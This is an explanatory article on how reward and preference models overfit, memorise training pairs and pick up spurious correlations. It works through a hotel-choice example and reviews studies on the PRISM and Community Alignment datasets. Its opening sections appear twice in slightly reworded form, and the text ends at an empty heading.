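# Overfitting and spurious correlation in models that infer individual human preferences

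## How a preference model is fitted to data

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of several options a person would choose. Travel sites and streaming services use such models to decide what to show first. Developers of AI chatbots ask people to compare answers, fit a preference model to the comparisons, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the model rates highly. This kind of model is called a reward model, and it gives each option a score meant to predict how much people, or one person, will prefer it.

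A reward model can fit noise in its sample, or it can rely on features that accompany a preference without causing it. Both problems are easy to miss because the model still looks accurate on its training data. They are worse when the model predicts one person's preferences, because that person may have supplied only a few dozen choices.

### Choices, ratings and past behaviour

A preference model can be fitted to a person's choices between two options, their ratings of single options, or records of what they click, book or edit in ordinary use. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) separates explicit feedback, such as ratings and corrections, from implicit feedback, such as engagement and editing behaviour.

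Most fitting methods require all of this data as preference pairs, each recording two options shown to a person and which one the person preferred. Ratings are easy to convert. If someone rates one answer 82 out of 100 and another 60, the first is recorded as preferred. This discards the 22-point gap, and the ratings can't be recovered from the resulting ranking. Behaviour can be converted too, with more guesswork. A booked hotel is treated as preferred to the hotels listed beside it, but the traveller may never have scrolled down to those.

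### One preference pair, worked through

Suppose a traveller is choosing between two hotels for a conference. Hotel A costs £120 a night, is 0.5 km from the venue and has a guest rating of 4.0. Hotel B costs £90 a night, is 2.5 km away and has a rating of 4.5. The traveller books A.

The features are price, distance and rating. The simplest reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose the model has learned the weights below from earlier choices.

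| Feature | Hotel A | Hotel B | A minus B | Weight | Contribution to score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (hundreds of pounds) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −2.0 | −0.60 |
| Distance (km) | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +1.00 |
| Guest rating | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | −0.50 |

The contributions sum to −0.10, so the model scores B slightly higher. To turn the difference into a probability, most work on reward models uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

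P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A difference of zero gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Here the difference is −0.10, which gives 47.5%, so the model assigned a slightly higher probability to the wrong option.

The logistic loss measures how wrong that prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person preferred. For this pair, it is −ln(0.475), or 0.74. If the model had given A a 90% chance, the loss would have been 0.11; at 10%, it would have been 2.30, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the total loss over all pairs small.

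Fitting usually adjusts the weights in small steps. For one pair, each weight moves in proportion to the difference in its feature (winner minus loser) multiplied by the probability the model gave the loser. With a step size of 0.5, the price weight goes from −2.0 to −1.92, the distance weight from −0.5 to −1.02 and the rating weight from 1.0 to 0.87. The model now gives A a 74% chance of being chosen, and the loss drops to 0.30.

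The traveller may have chosen A only for the short walk. But because A was also more expensive and lower-rated, the update slightly reduced both the model's penalty on high prices and the weight it gives to ratings. One pair cannot show which feature led to the choice. A second pair, with two hotels equally far away and equally well rated, would give some evidence about price alone. Many varied pairs are needed to estimate the weights separately.

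With linear scores like these, fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) points this out for a standard method of training language models on preferences. When the options are texts, a neural network computes the score directly from the text rather than from a hand-written list of features, and training adjusts the network's parameters using the same loss.

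In the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 points to every hotel in the city changes no predicted choice. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) shows that, under suitable assumptions, choice data can identify the difference between two rewards but never their absolute level. The size of the fitted weights depends on both how strong a person's preferences are and how consistently they choose. Two travellers can trade price against distance at the same rate, but if one of them answers erratically, that person's fitted weights will all be smaller.

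Because the model gives each option a single score, it cannot represent someone who reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### People, observations per person, and features

People often confuse three numbers when they describe how much data a preference model has: the number of people who supplied choices, the number of observations from each person, and the number of features (or, in a neural network, adjustable parameters) whose influence the model has to estimate.

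*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset of people's reactions to chatbots. The researchers surveyed 1,500 people about their backgrounds, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. Participants then held live conversations with chatbots, ideally six each: two on any topic, two on something they valued and two on something controversial. In the opening turn, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the participant's message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation alone, offering two answers at each later turn.

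PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, each linked to an individual's profile. Few datasets have what personalised preference learning requires, so *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalised fine-tuning, builds on PRISM.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, converted the ratings into about 57,900 preference pairs from 1,396 users, which is only roughly 41 pairs per person.

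Even 41 pairs overstates how much independent information there is about each participant. Four ratings in an opening turn produce six pairs, but these are not six separate judgements, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Only about 19,200 of PRISM's turns came after an opening turn, and each of those can supply at most one pair, so at least two thirds of all the pairs must come from the 8,011 opening turns. The average participant had fewer than six opening turns, so the information about any one participant comes from a few topics that the participant chose to bring up.

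Verhoeven and colleagues fitted their reward models by adjusting 22.5 million parameters of a small language model, close to 400 for every pair in the dataset. Parameters are not the same thing as features, and the network was already trained on a great deal of text, which gives it a starting point. Still, 41 pairs, which are enough for a decent estimate of three hotel weights, are far too few on their own to set 22.5 million parameters.

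Adding people to the training data also has a different effect from adding observations per person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derived an upper bound on the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its true average loss across a population. The bound shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows, but levels off above zero if the number of people stays fixed and each answers more questions. Intuitively, even a million answers from each of ten travellers would leave an eleventh traveller's preferences uncertain.

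For a fixed total number of pairs, the bound is smallest when each pair comes from a newly sampled person. Sampling this way is useful for learning what people in general prefer, but inferring a particular person's taste still requires several choices from that person. In their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues gave their model between 10 and a few dozen rated pairs from each new simulated user before testing it.

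## How a preference model is fitted to data

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of several options a person would choose. Travel sites and streaming services use preference models to decide what to show first. Developers of AI chatbots ask people to compare answers, fit a preference model to the comparisons, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the model rates highly. A preference model that gives an option a score meant to predict how much people, or one person, will prefer it is called a reward model.

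A reward model can fit noise in its sample, or it can rely on features that accompany a preference without causing it. Both problems are easy to miss because the model still looks accurate on its training data. They are worse when the model must predict the preferences of one particular person, who may have supplied only a few dozen choices.

### Choices, ratings and past behaviour

A preference model can be fitted to a person's choices between two options, their ratings of individual options, or records of what they click, book or edit in the normal course of using a system. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) separates explicit feedback, such as ratings and corrections, from implicit feedback, such as engagement and editing behaviour.

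Most fitting methods take all of this data as preference pairs. A preference pair is two options shown to a person, with a record of which one the person preferred. Ratings convert easily. If someone gives one answer 82 out of 100 and another 60, the first is recorded as preferred. The conversion discards the 22-point gap, and nobody can recover ratings from a ranking. Converting behaviour takes more guesswork. A booked hotel is treated as preferred to the hotels listed beside it, but the traveller may never have scrolled down to those.

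### One preference pair, worked through

A traveller is choosing between two hotels for a conference. Hotel A costs £120 a night, is 0.5 km from the venue and has a guest rating of 4.0. Hotel B costs £90 a night, is 2.5 km away and has a rating of 4.5. The traveller books Hotel A.

The features are price, distance and rating. The simplest reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose fitting the model to earlier choices has produced the weights below.

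| Feature | Hotel A | Hotel B | A minus B | Weight | Contribution to score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (hundreds of pounds) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −2.0 | −0.60 |
| Distance (km) | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +1.00 |
| Guest rating | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | −0.50 |

The contributions sum to −0.10, so B scores slightly higher. To turn the difference into a probability, most work on reward models uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

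P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A difference of zero gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Here, a difference of −0.10 gives 47.5%, which is close to 50% but on the wrong side of it.

The logistic loss measures how wrong the model's prediction was. For each pair, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person preferred. For this pair it is −ln(0.475), or 0.74. If the model had given A a 90% chance, the loss would have been 0.11; at 10% it would have been 2.30, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the total loss over all pairs small.

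Fitting usually adjusts the weights in small steps. For one pair, each weight changes by the step size times the feature difference (winner minus loser) times the probability the model gave to the loser. With a step size of 0.5, the price weight goes from −2.0 to −1.92, the distance weight from −0.5 to −1.02 and the rating weight from 1.0 to 0.87. The model now gives A a 74% chance of being chosen, and the loss drops to 0.30.

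The traveller may have chosen A purely for the short walk, but the update also weakened the penalty on high prices and the credit for good ratings, because A was more expensive and lower-rated. One pair is not enough to tell which feature drove the choice. A second pair, with two hotels equally far away and equally well rated, would isolate the effect of price. The model can separate the weights only after many varied pairs.

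With linear scores like these, fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a standard method of training language models on preferences. When the options are texts, a neural network computes the score directly from the text, so nobody has to list the features. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the same loss.

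Two properties of the Bradley–Terry model limit how the fitted result can be interpreted. First, only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 points to every hotel's score changes no predicted choice. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) shows formally that, under suitable assumptions, choice data can identify the difference between two rewards but not, in general, their absolute level. Second, the size of the weights reflects both how strong a person's preferences are and how consistently they choose. Two travellers may trade price against distance at the same rate, but if one of them answers erratically, that person's fitted weights will all be smaller.

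Because the model gives each option a single score, it also cannot represent someone who reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### People, observations per person, and features

People often confuse three measures of how much data a preference model has: the number of people who supplied choices, the number of observations from each person, and the number of features (or, in a neural network, adjustable parameters) whose influence the fitting has to estimate.

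*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset of people's reactions to chatbots. The researchers surveyed 1,500 people about their backgrounds, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. Participants then held live conversations with chatbots, ideally six each: two on anything they liked, two on something they valued and two on something controversial. In the opening turn, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the participant's message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation alone, giving two answers at each later turn.

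PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, each linked to an individual's profile. Few datasets have what personalised preference learning requires, and *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalised fine-tuning, also builds on PRISM.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, converted the ratings into about 57,900 preference pairs from 1,396 users, or only about 41 pairs per person.

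Even 41 pairs per participant overstates the amount of independent evidence. Four ratings in an opening turn can produce six pairs, but these are not six separate judgements, because if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. Only about 19,200 of PRISM's 27,172 turns came after an opening turn, and each of those can supply at most one pair. At least two thirds of all the pairs must therefore come from the 8,011 opening turns, of which the average participant had fewer than six. The data on any one participant therefore depend on a handful of topics which that person chose.

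Verhoeven and colleagues fitted their reward models by adjusting 22.5 million parameters of a small language model, close to 400 for every pair in the dataset. Parameters are not the same as features, and a network already trained on a large amount of text does not have to learn everything from the pairs. Still, 41 pairs, which are a decent basis for estimating three hotel weights, are far too few on their own to set 22.5 million parameters.

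Adding more people to the training data has a different effect from adding more observations per person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derived an upper bound on the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its true average loss across a population. The bound shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows, but levels off above zero if the number of people stays fixed and each of them answers more questions. Intuitively, even a million answers from each of ten travellers would not reliably show what an eleventh prefers.

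For a fixed total of pairs, the bound is smallest when every pair comes from a different person. Sampling this way works well for learning about a population, but inferring a particular person's taste still requires several choices from that person. Barreto and colleagues used 30 pairs from each new (simulated) user in one experiment and 10 in another to adapt their model before testing it.

### Overfitting

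Overfitting means fitting details of the training sample that do not recur in new data from the same source. In the hotel example, a model fitted to only the single booking would overfit. Doubling any set of weights that ranks A above B lowers the loss, so the weights would grow without limit and the model would make near-certain predictions from one booking. To prevent this, practitioners commonly add a penalty on large weights or stop the fitting early.

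The usual way to catch overfitting is to test on held-out data, meaning data kept out of training and used only to test predictions. Loss on the training pairs keeps falling as fitting goes on, while loss on the held-out pairs falls and then starts to rise. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their models did best on held-out pairs after a single pass through the training data, and that longer runs did substantially worse. (They trained for three passes anyway, because memorisation was what they wanted to study.)

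### Causal and spurious features

A feature of an option is causal if changing it alone changes the target person's preference. A spurious feature predicts preference in the training data, but changing it alone has no effect on the preference. In their hotel experiments, Moya and colleagues made price, distance and rating causal, and building age, lobby size and number of employees spurious. The spurious features had no effect on the simulated preferences, but in the training data they rose and fell with the quality of the hotel.

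A spurious feature can come to predict preference by accident or for a lasting reason, and the difference decides whether more data helps.

An accidental correlation is an association produced by chance in a finite sample. Suppose the booking records include whether a hotel's street number is even, and the traveller has made 41 choices, each between an even-numbered hotel and an odd-numbered one. The probability that the traveller picks the even-numbered hotel at least 28 times by chance alone is about 1.4%. But with a hundred independent irrelevant features like this, the probability that at least one matches the choices that well is about 75%. A model that gives weight to such a feature has overfitted, and it will probably predict the traveller's next 41 choices less accurately than the first 41.

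A persistent correlation is present in the source of the data, so more data from that source confirms it. Suppose the traveller cares about good service, the records contain no measure of service, and well-run hotels in this city tend to have large lobbies. Lobby size will then predict the traveller's bookings there, in later months and in much larger samples. Testing on held-out data from the same city will not reveal the problem, because lobby size does improve predictions there. Errors appear when there is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. If the traveller visits an old town where the best-run hotels have only a desk in a corridor, the model will recommend the wrong hotels.

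### Whose preference?

Because a spurious feature is defined relative to a target person, the same feature can be spurious for one person and not for another. Length is the standard example in work on chatbots. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models in PRISM to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not confound people's preferences. Treating length as a confounder is right for a reader who judges only the content, but Gârbacea counts the wish for a concise definition, or for a detailed explanation with examples, as a legitimate difference between people. Barreto and colleagues built this difference into their simulated users by having each one like or dislike each of 13 text features, including length. Length therefore affects these users' preferences by design, in opposite directions for different users.

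Moya and colleagues use "spurious" a little differently. For them, a spurious feature is one the designer does not want to determine the model's behaviour, even though it may influence the people who label the data. This definition suits a developer with a fixed idea of quality, but it works badly for predicting one person's preferences. If longer answers sway that person, a model that ignores length misses part of their taste.

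The choice of target also determines what sort of model to fit. A pooled model is a single model fitted to everyone's data and applied to everyone. A personalised model makes predictions that depend on the person, for instance by giving each person a separate set of weights. If one reader has a weight of +1 on length and another has −1, the first prefers an answer one unit longer than its rival 73% of the time and the second 27%. A pooled model fitted to equal amounts of data from both gives length a weight of zero and predicts 50% for each, so length looks irrelevant even though it matters to both readers. If seven readers in ten like long answers, the pooled weight turns positive, and the model wrongly predicts that the other three like them too.

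Barreto and colleagues show that when everybody has the same preferences, letting the model distinguish between people does not raise the best achievable accuracy and generally loosens their guarantee on the model's error, so it may need more data. When people disagree, personalising the model can substantially raise the best achievable accuracy, but each person's weights must then be estimated from that person's few pairs, unless the model also uses other people's data through partial pooling.

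## How preference models memorise their training data

One booking was enough to send the hotel weights towards infinity. More bookings fix this only if the model doesn't have many features. A linear model with 20 features can usually reproduce any set of answers to 20 comparisons, even if the traveller chose each answer by flipping a coin.

### Twenty comparisons, twenty features

Each comparison supplies 20 feature differences, and the model's score difference is a weighted sum of them. The model fits the traveller's choices if this sum equals, for example, +1 whenever the traveller took the first hotel and −1 whenever they took the second. Twenty comparisons therefore give 20 equations with 20 unknown weights. These equations have a solution for every possible set of targets if the comparisons are linearly independent, which means that no comparison's list of differences is a sum of multiples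 of the other lists. Some set of weights then fits each of the 1,048,576 possible patterns of 20 choices.

Suppose a traveller sees 20 pairs of hotels, and the hotels in each pair differ in only one yes-or-no feature. In one pair only one hotel serves breakfast, in another only one has a gym, in another only one has an even street number, and so on. The traveller cares only about breakfast, so they choose the hotel that serves it and flip a coin for the other 19 pairs.

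Fitting gives breakfast a positive weight and every other feature a weight whose sign matches a coin flip. The model now ranks all 20 training pairs correctly. On new pairs in which the hotels differ on all 20 features, with each feature equally likely to belong to either hotel, it predicts 59% of the traveller's choices. A model that used only breakfast would predict all of them. The fitted model does worse because its 20 weights all have the same size, so it in effect counts how many features favour each hotel, and 19 of those features are irrelevant.

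These weights have no finite limit either. The model gives every recorded choice a 99.3% chance at size 5 and 99.995% at size 10, and the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow to infinity. Statisticians call data like this separable. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) states the general rule that logistic regression has a finite best estimate if and only if no linear boundary separates the two outcomes. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) credits this condition to Albert and Anderson in 1984.

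Preference models memorise their training data partly because preference pairs record which option a person chose but not how strongly they preferred it. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the usual loss sets the target probability at 100% for every recorded winner, even if the person only just preferred it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 100% requires an infinite difference in score between the two options.

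A model can fit coin flips perfectly even when it has fewer features than comparisons. A standard counting argument gives the exact probability for 20 features, provided that every set of 20 comparisons is linearly independent. With 30 comparisons, there is a 97% chance that some set of weights reproduces all the coin flips. With 40 the chance is exactly 50%, and with 41, the average number per person in PRISM, it is 44%. With 60 it is below 1%.

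Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved that the change becomes abrupt in large problems with normally distributed features. Above a certain ratio of features to observations, a finite estimate almost never exists. This threshold is lower when the features affect the outcome more strongly. A traveller with firm, consistent tastes is therefore more likely to produce separable data than one who chooses at random, so diverging weights don't by themselves show that the model has fitted noise.

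### What a penalty on the weights does

A common form of penalty adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the total loss. The number λ sets how strong the penalty is. Larger weights still reduce the loss on the training pairs, but past some point the penalty costs more than the improvement is worth, so the best weights are finite. For the 20 hotel pairs, the results are:

| Penalty λ | Size of each weight | Probability given to each training choice | Loss per training pair | Loss per new pair |
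|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fitting stopped at weight 10) | 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 12.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 84% | 0.18 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 52% | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Accuracy is the same in every row: 100% on the training pairs and 59% on new ones. The penalty shrinks all 20 weights equally, so it changes how confident the model is but not which hotel it ranks higher. Confidence still affects the loss. A model that always answered 50% would have a loss of 0.69 on new pairs, and only the strongest penalty in the table gives a lower loss. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends testing reward models for calibration (whether choices given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time) as well as for accuracy on held-out pairs.

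A penalty can also improve the ranking when the data contain more evidence about some features than others. Suppose the traveller had seen five breakfast pairs and chosen breakfast each time, making 24 comparisons in all. With λ at 5, breakfast gets a weight of 0.40 while the other 19 features stay at 0.095, and accuracy on new pairs rises to 82%. Without a penalty, every weight keeps growing, but breakfast's lead over the others settles at about 1.6. That lead hardly matters once the weights are large, and accuracy drops to 68%.

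The unpenalised model's slow drift towards equal weights is an example of a general result. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that when gradient descent, the usual small-step fitting procedure, runs on separable data, the weights grow without limit but their proportions approach those of the maximum-margin solution. Among weights of a fixed overall size, this solution has the largest score difference on the least clear-cut training pair. This happens very slowly, so the proportions keep changing long after the model ranks every training pair correctly.

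Stopping training early works much like a penalty, because at the start the breakfast weight grows five times as fast as the others. Reward-model developers commonly train for only one pass through the data, although *RewardBench 2* (2025) cites several projects that got strong results from two or more. Cross-validation is a less arbitrary way to decide when to stop. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) splits the data into ten parts, uses each in turn as the test set, and chooses the number of updates that predicts best. It also attributes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model's severe failures on small datasets to overfitting.

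Another remedy is to give the model a finite target. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes a loss called IPO, which penalises any departure from a fixed gap between the winner's score and the loser's. With linear scores, this turns the problem into ordinary linear regression, so the weights no longer diverge. The model can still memorise its training data, because linear regression with 20 features can fit 20 independent comparisons exactly, even those where the person chose at random.

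### Inconsistent answers

People's answers to the same question vary. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose scores for two options differ by 0.5 will choose the lower-scoring one 38% of the time. The dataset records that choice like any other, and a flexible enough model will fit it.

For one simulation, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 preference labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them disagreed with the true scores. The scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, though a little less cleanly. The paper's hypothesis is that more samples are needed for the noise to average out. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) made as many as 80% of its simulated comparisons nearly 50–50, and the learned models made worse choices as that share grew.

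*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this on real data. The experimenters trained an eight-billion-parameter language model as a reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 8,700 training comparisons that records how strongly the rater preferred one answer, on a seven-level scale. They replaced some of the labels with random ones before training, then tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs where guessing scores about 50%.

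| Share of labels replaced at random | Average accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

Accuracy held up well because the remaining correct labels agree with each other and random errors do not. But this is little reassurance for a model of one person. If a third of a participant's 41 pairs were mislabelled, the model would have about 27 correct pairs and 14 incorrect ones. Even without added noise, the HelpSteer2 model predicted the exact strength of preference for 60% of its training pairs and only 30% of test pairs.

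### When memorising does no harm

A model can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict new data well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Whether this happens depends on where the model stores the noise.

Suppose a traveller chooses 100 times between a hotel with breakfast and one without, and picks the one without by mistake ten times. The model also has the name of each breakfast hotel as a feature, and each name appears only once. The maximum-margin solution fits all 100 choices by giving breakfast a positive weight and giving large negative weights to the names of the ten breakfast hotels that the traveller passed over. In a new pair with unfamiliar names, only the breakfast weight counts, so the model predicts breakfast and is right 90% of the time. No model with these features could do better. In the earlier example, the memorised coin flips affected every new prediction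 because the features used to memorise them recurred in the new pairs.

Theorists have proved versions of this for more realistic models. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (2022) shows that neural networks trained on the logistic loss can fit every wrong label in their training data and still reach the best achievable error rate when the underlying pattern is linear. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) extends the result for linear maximum-margin models to a wider range of data, but finds an abrupt change in its error bounds when labels are noisy. However, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that only some of the weight settings that fit the training data generalise well.

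The damage from memorising can be modest. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained their reward models for extra passes, accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on a second dataset. These averages don't show which pairs the models memorised, which is what the researchers wanted to find out.

### Measuring memorisation pair by pair

A model that gets a training pair right may have memorised it, or may have been able to predict it anyway. Verhoeven and colleagues separated these cases with a measure from earlier work on language models called counterfactual memorisation:

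counterfactual memorisation = average probability given to the person's choice by models trained on the pair − average probability given to it by models not trained on the pair

If the average is 95% for models trained on a pair and 40% for models trained without it, the pair scores 0.55, because seeing it in training made the models much more likely to get it right. If the averages are 95% and 93%, it scores 0.02. A pair that the models get wrong in both cases also scores near zero, so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately.

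To compute the averages, the researchers trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of each dataset. Each pair was included in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. The researchers assigned whole users to subsets, so that a model tested on a held-out pair had seen none of that user's other answers.

Besides PRISM, the researchers used the English-language part of Community Alignment, which has about 770 users in India and the United States. At each turn of a conversation, a user picked the best of four responses written by the same language model. Pairing the chosen response with each of the other three gives three pairs per turn and about 137,000 in all, or nearly 180 per user.

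After training, the models gave high probabilities to most pairs whether or not they had seen them, and pairs with high counterfactual memorisation were rare. To find out what set those pairs apart, the researchers annotated every response with 84 features. The features covered length and complexity, emotion, politeness, conversational function (such as apologising or giving an opinion), human-like self-description, sycophancy, and behaviours such as complying with a request or refusing it. The researchers added the datasets' records of the users, the conversations and, in PRISM, the model that wrote each response. A small neural network then predicted each pair's two averages and its memorisation score from these features.

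The R² values below measure how well the model predicted pairs left out of its training. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average for every pair.

| Dataset | Average when trained on the pair | Average when not trained on it | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Community Alignment | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

So the features account for a good part of the reward models' behaviour, but well under half of the variation in memorisation itself.

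### What the reward models memorised

The gap between a user's ratings of two responses was one of the strongest predictors of memorisation. Models gave the user's choice a higher probability when the gap was wide, but the increase was much larger for models trained on the pair. In PRISM, the gap's effect was about three times as large for trained-on pairs as for held-out ones. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation, because a good reward model would learn general rules for the obvious pairs, where the gap is wide, and memorise only the subtle ones.

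The PRISM evidence for this finding is weaker than it looks, because the training loss included the rating gap. The researchers took this loss from the developers of Llama 2, whom they quote as saying that such a term helps when responses clearly differ and hurts when they are similar. The Community Alignment results are better evidence, because the pattern still appeared without this term in the loss. But that dataset has no ratings, so the researchers had to estimate the gap from cases where several users answered the same prompt.

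In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which of the 21 chatbots had written each response. The reward models received only the text, but each chatbot has a recognisable style. The reward models consistently scored some chatbots higher than others, in an order close to the users' own average ratings. When a user preferred a response from a generally unpopular chatbot, the reward models did badly unless the pair was in their training data. They had learned which chatbots people tend to like and memorised the exceptions. These exceptions may be the most informative part of the data about one person's preferences.

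In the Community Alignment dataset, the models did much worse on held-out pairs from users whose education had ended at secondary school or earlier. The models had no access to users' education levels, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English proficiency or choice of topics. Unlike the other users, nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators ran to reach less educated people. The researchers conclude that the models memorised a trace of how the data was collected. That is plausible, but education and recruitment wave overlap so closely that the data can't rule out a real difference in taste.

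The models also relied too heavily on simple cues. They easily predicted a user's choice when the user preferred a longer, more complex response or one that complied with the request, but had to memorise cases where the user preferred a short answer or a refusal. A separate analysis of features extracted automatically from a language model's internal representations tentatively supported this for PRISM but found little clear structure in Community Alignment.

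### How far these findings carry

Each held-out average uses only five training runs, so the memorisation scores are noisy, which may partly explain the low R² values. The results also show only correlation. Showing that a particular chatbot's wording causes memorisation would require changing that wording, or the model's internal representation of it, and measuring the effect on memorisation.

When the data is split by user, a model trained on one of a user's pairs has also trained on all that user's other pairs, about 40 in PRISM. A high memorisation score could therefore mean that the model memorised the pair, or that it learned something true about the person and recognised them from how they write prompts. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that their method could confuse differences between pairs with differences between users. They think this is unlikely because scores vary much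 more within each user's pairs than between users.

The reward models were also much smaller than leading ones. All the main results come from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters. The researchers repeated the work with a three-billion-parameter model from the same family, including each pair in eight training runs and leaving it out of two. The scores for individual pairs correlated strongly between the two sizes, and in PRISM the same groups of features mattered most. The larger model memorised slightly more, but its predictions on held-out pairs barely improved. The researchers draw no conclusions about models above ten billion parameters.

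They also adjusted only about 2% of the model's parameters, to save computing power. Earlier studies they cite found that models memorise less when trained this way than when all their parameters are adjusted, so a reward model trained in full may memorise more than these did.

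## Which spurious correlations larger samples remove

An irrelevant feature that matches someone's choices by luck will usually match them less well as more choices are collected. A short derivation gives the rate at which such accidental correlations shrink, but it assumes conditions that preference data often don't meet. A large dataset can also hold much less information than one would expect from its size.

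### How fast chance correlations shrink

The traveller chose 41 times between an even-numbered hotel and an odd-numbered one. If each booking scores +1 for the even-numbered hotel and −1 for the other, the average score measures how strongly street number correlates with choice. The average is 1 if the traveller always picks the even-numbered hotel and 0 if the bookings split equally. Picking the even-numbered hotel 28 times gives (28 − 13)/41, or 0.37.

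If street number is irrelevant, each score is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n scores has variance n, and their average has variance n/n², or 1/n. The standard deviation of a chance correlation is therefore 1/√n, which is 0.16 for 41 bookings and 0.016 for 4,100.

A model looks at many features, and the luckiest one does the damage. For one irrelevant feature, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on averages) puts the probability of a chance correlation beyond r in either direction at no more than 2e^(−nr²/2). With d features, the probability that at least one gets that far is at most d times as large, whether or not the features are related to each other. This bound becomes small once r is a little above

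√(2 ln d / n)

so the strongest chance correlation grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features.

*Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (Zhang, 2015) gives a more accurate version for small samples, √(1 − d^(−2/(n−2))), which approaches the simple formula as n grows. The table uses the exact distribution behind that result and assumes independent, normally distributed features. The strongest correlation exceeds the value shown half the time.

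| Observations | Standard deviation of one chance correlation | Strongest among 1,000 irrelevant features | Strongest among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 41 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 50,000 | 0.0045 | 0.015 | 0.022 |

With 20 observations, the most strongly correlated of 1,000 irrelevant features looks like an excellent predictor, but with 50,000 observations its correlation is negligible. A causal feature with a true correlation of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from features correlated by chance at 41 observations, but at 50,000 its correlation would be nearly seven times as strong as the strongest chance correlation.

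The sample size required to limit chance correlations grows slowly with the number of features. Keeping the strongest chance correlation to about 0.05 takes roughly 5,500 observations with a thousand features and 11,000 with a million.

### What the result assumes

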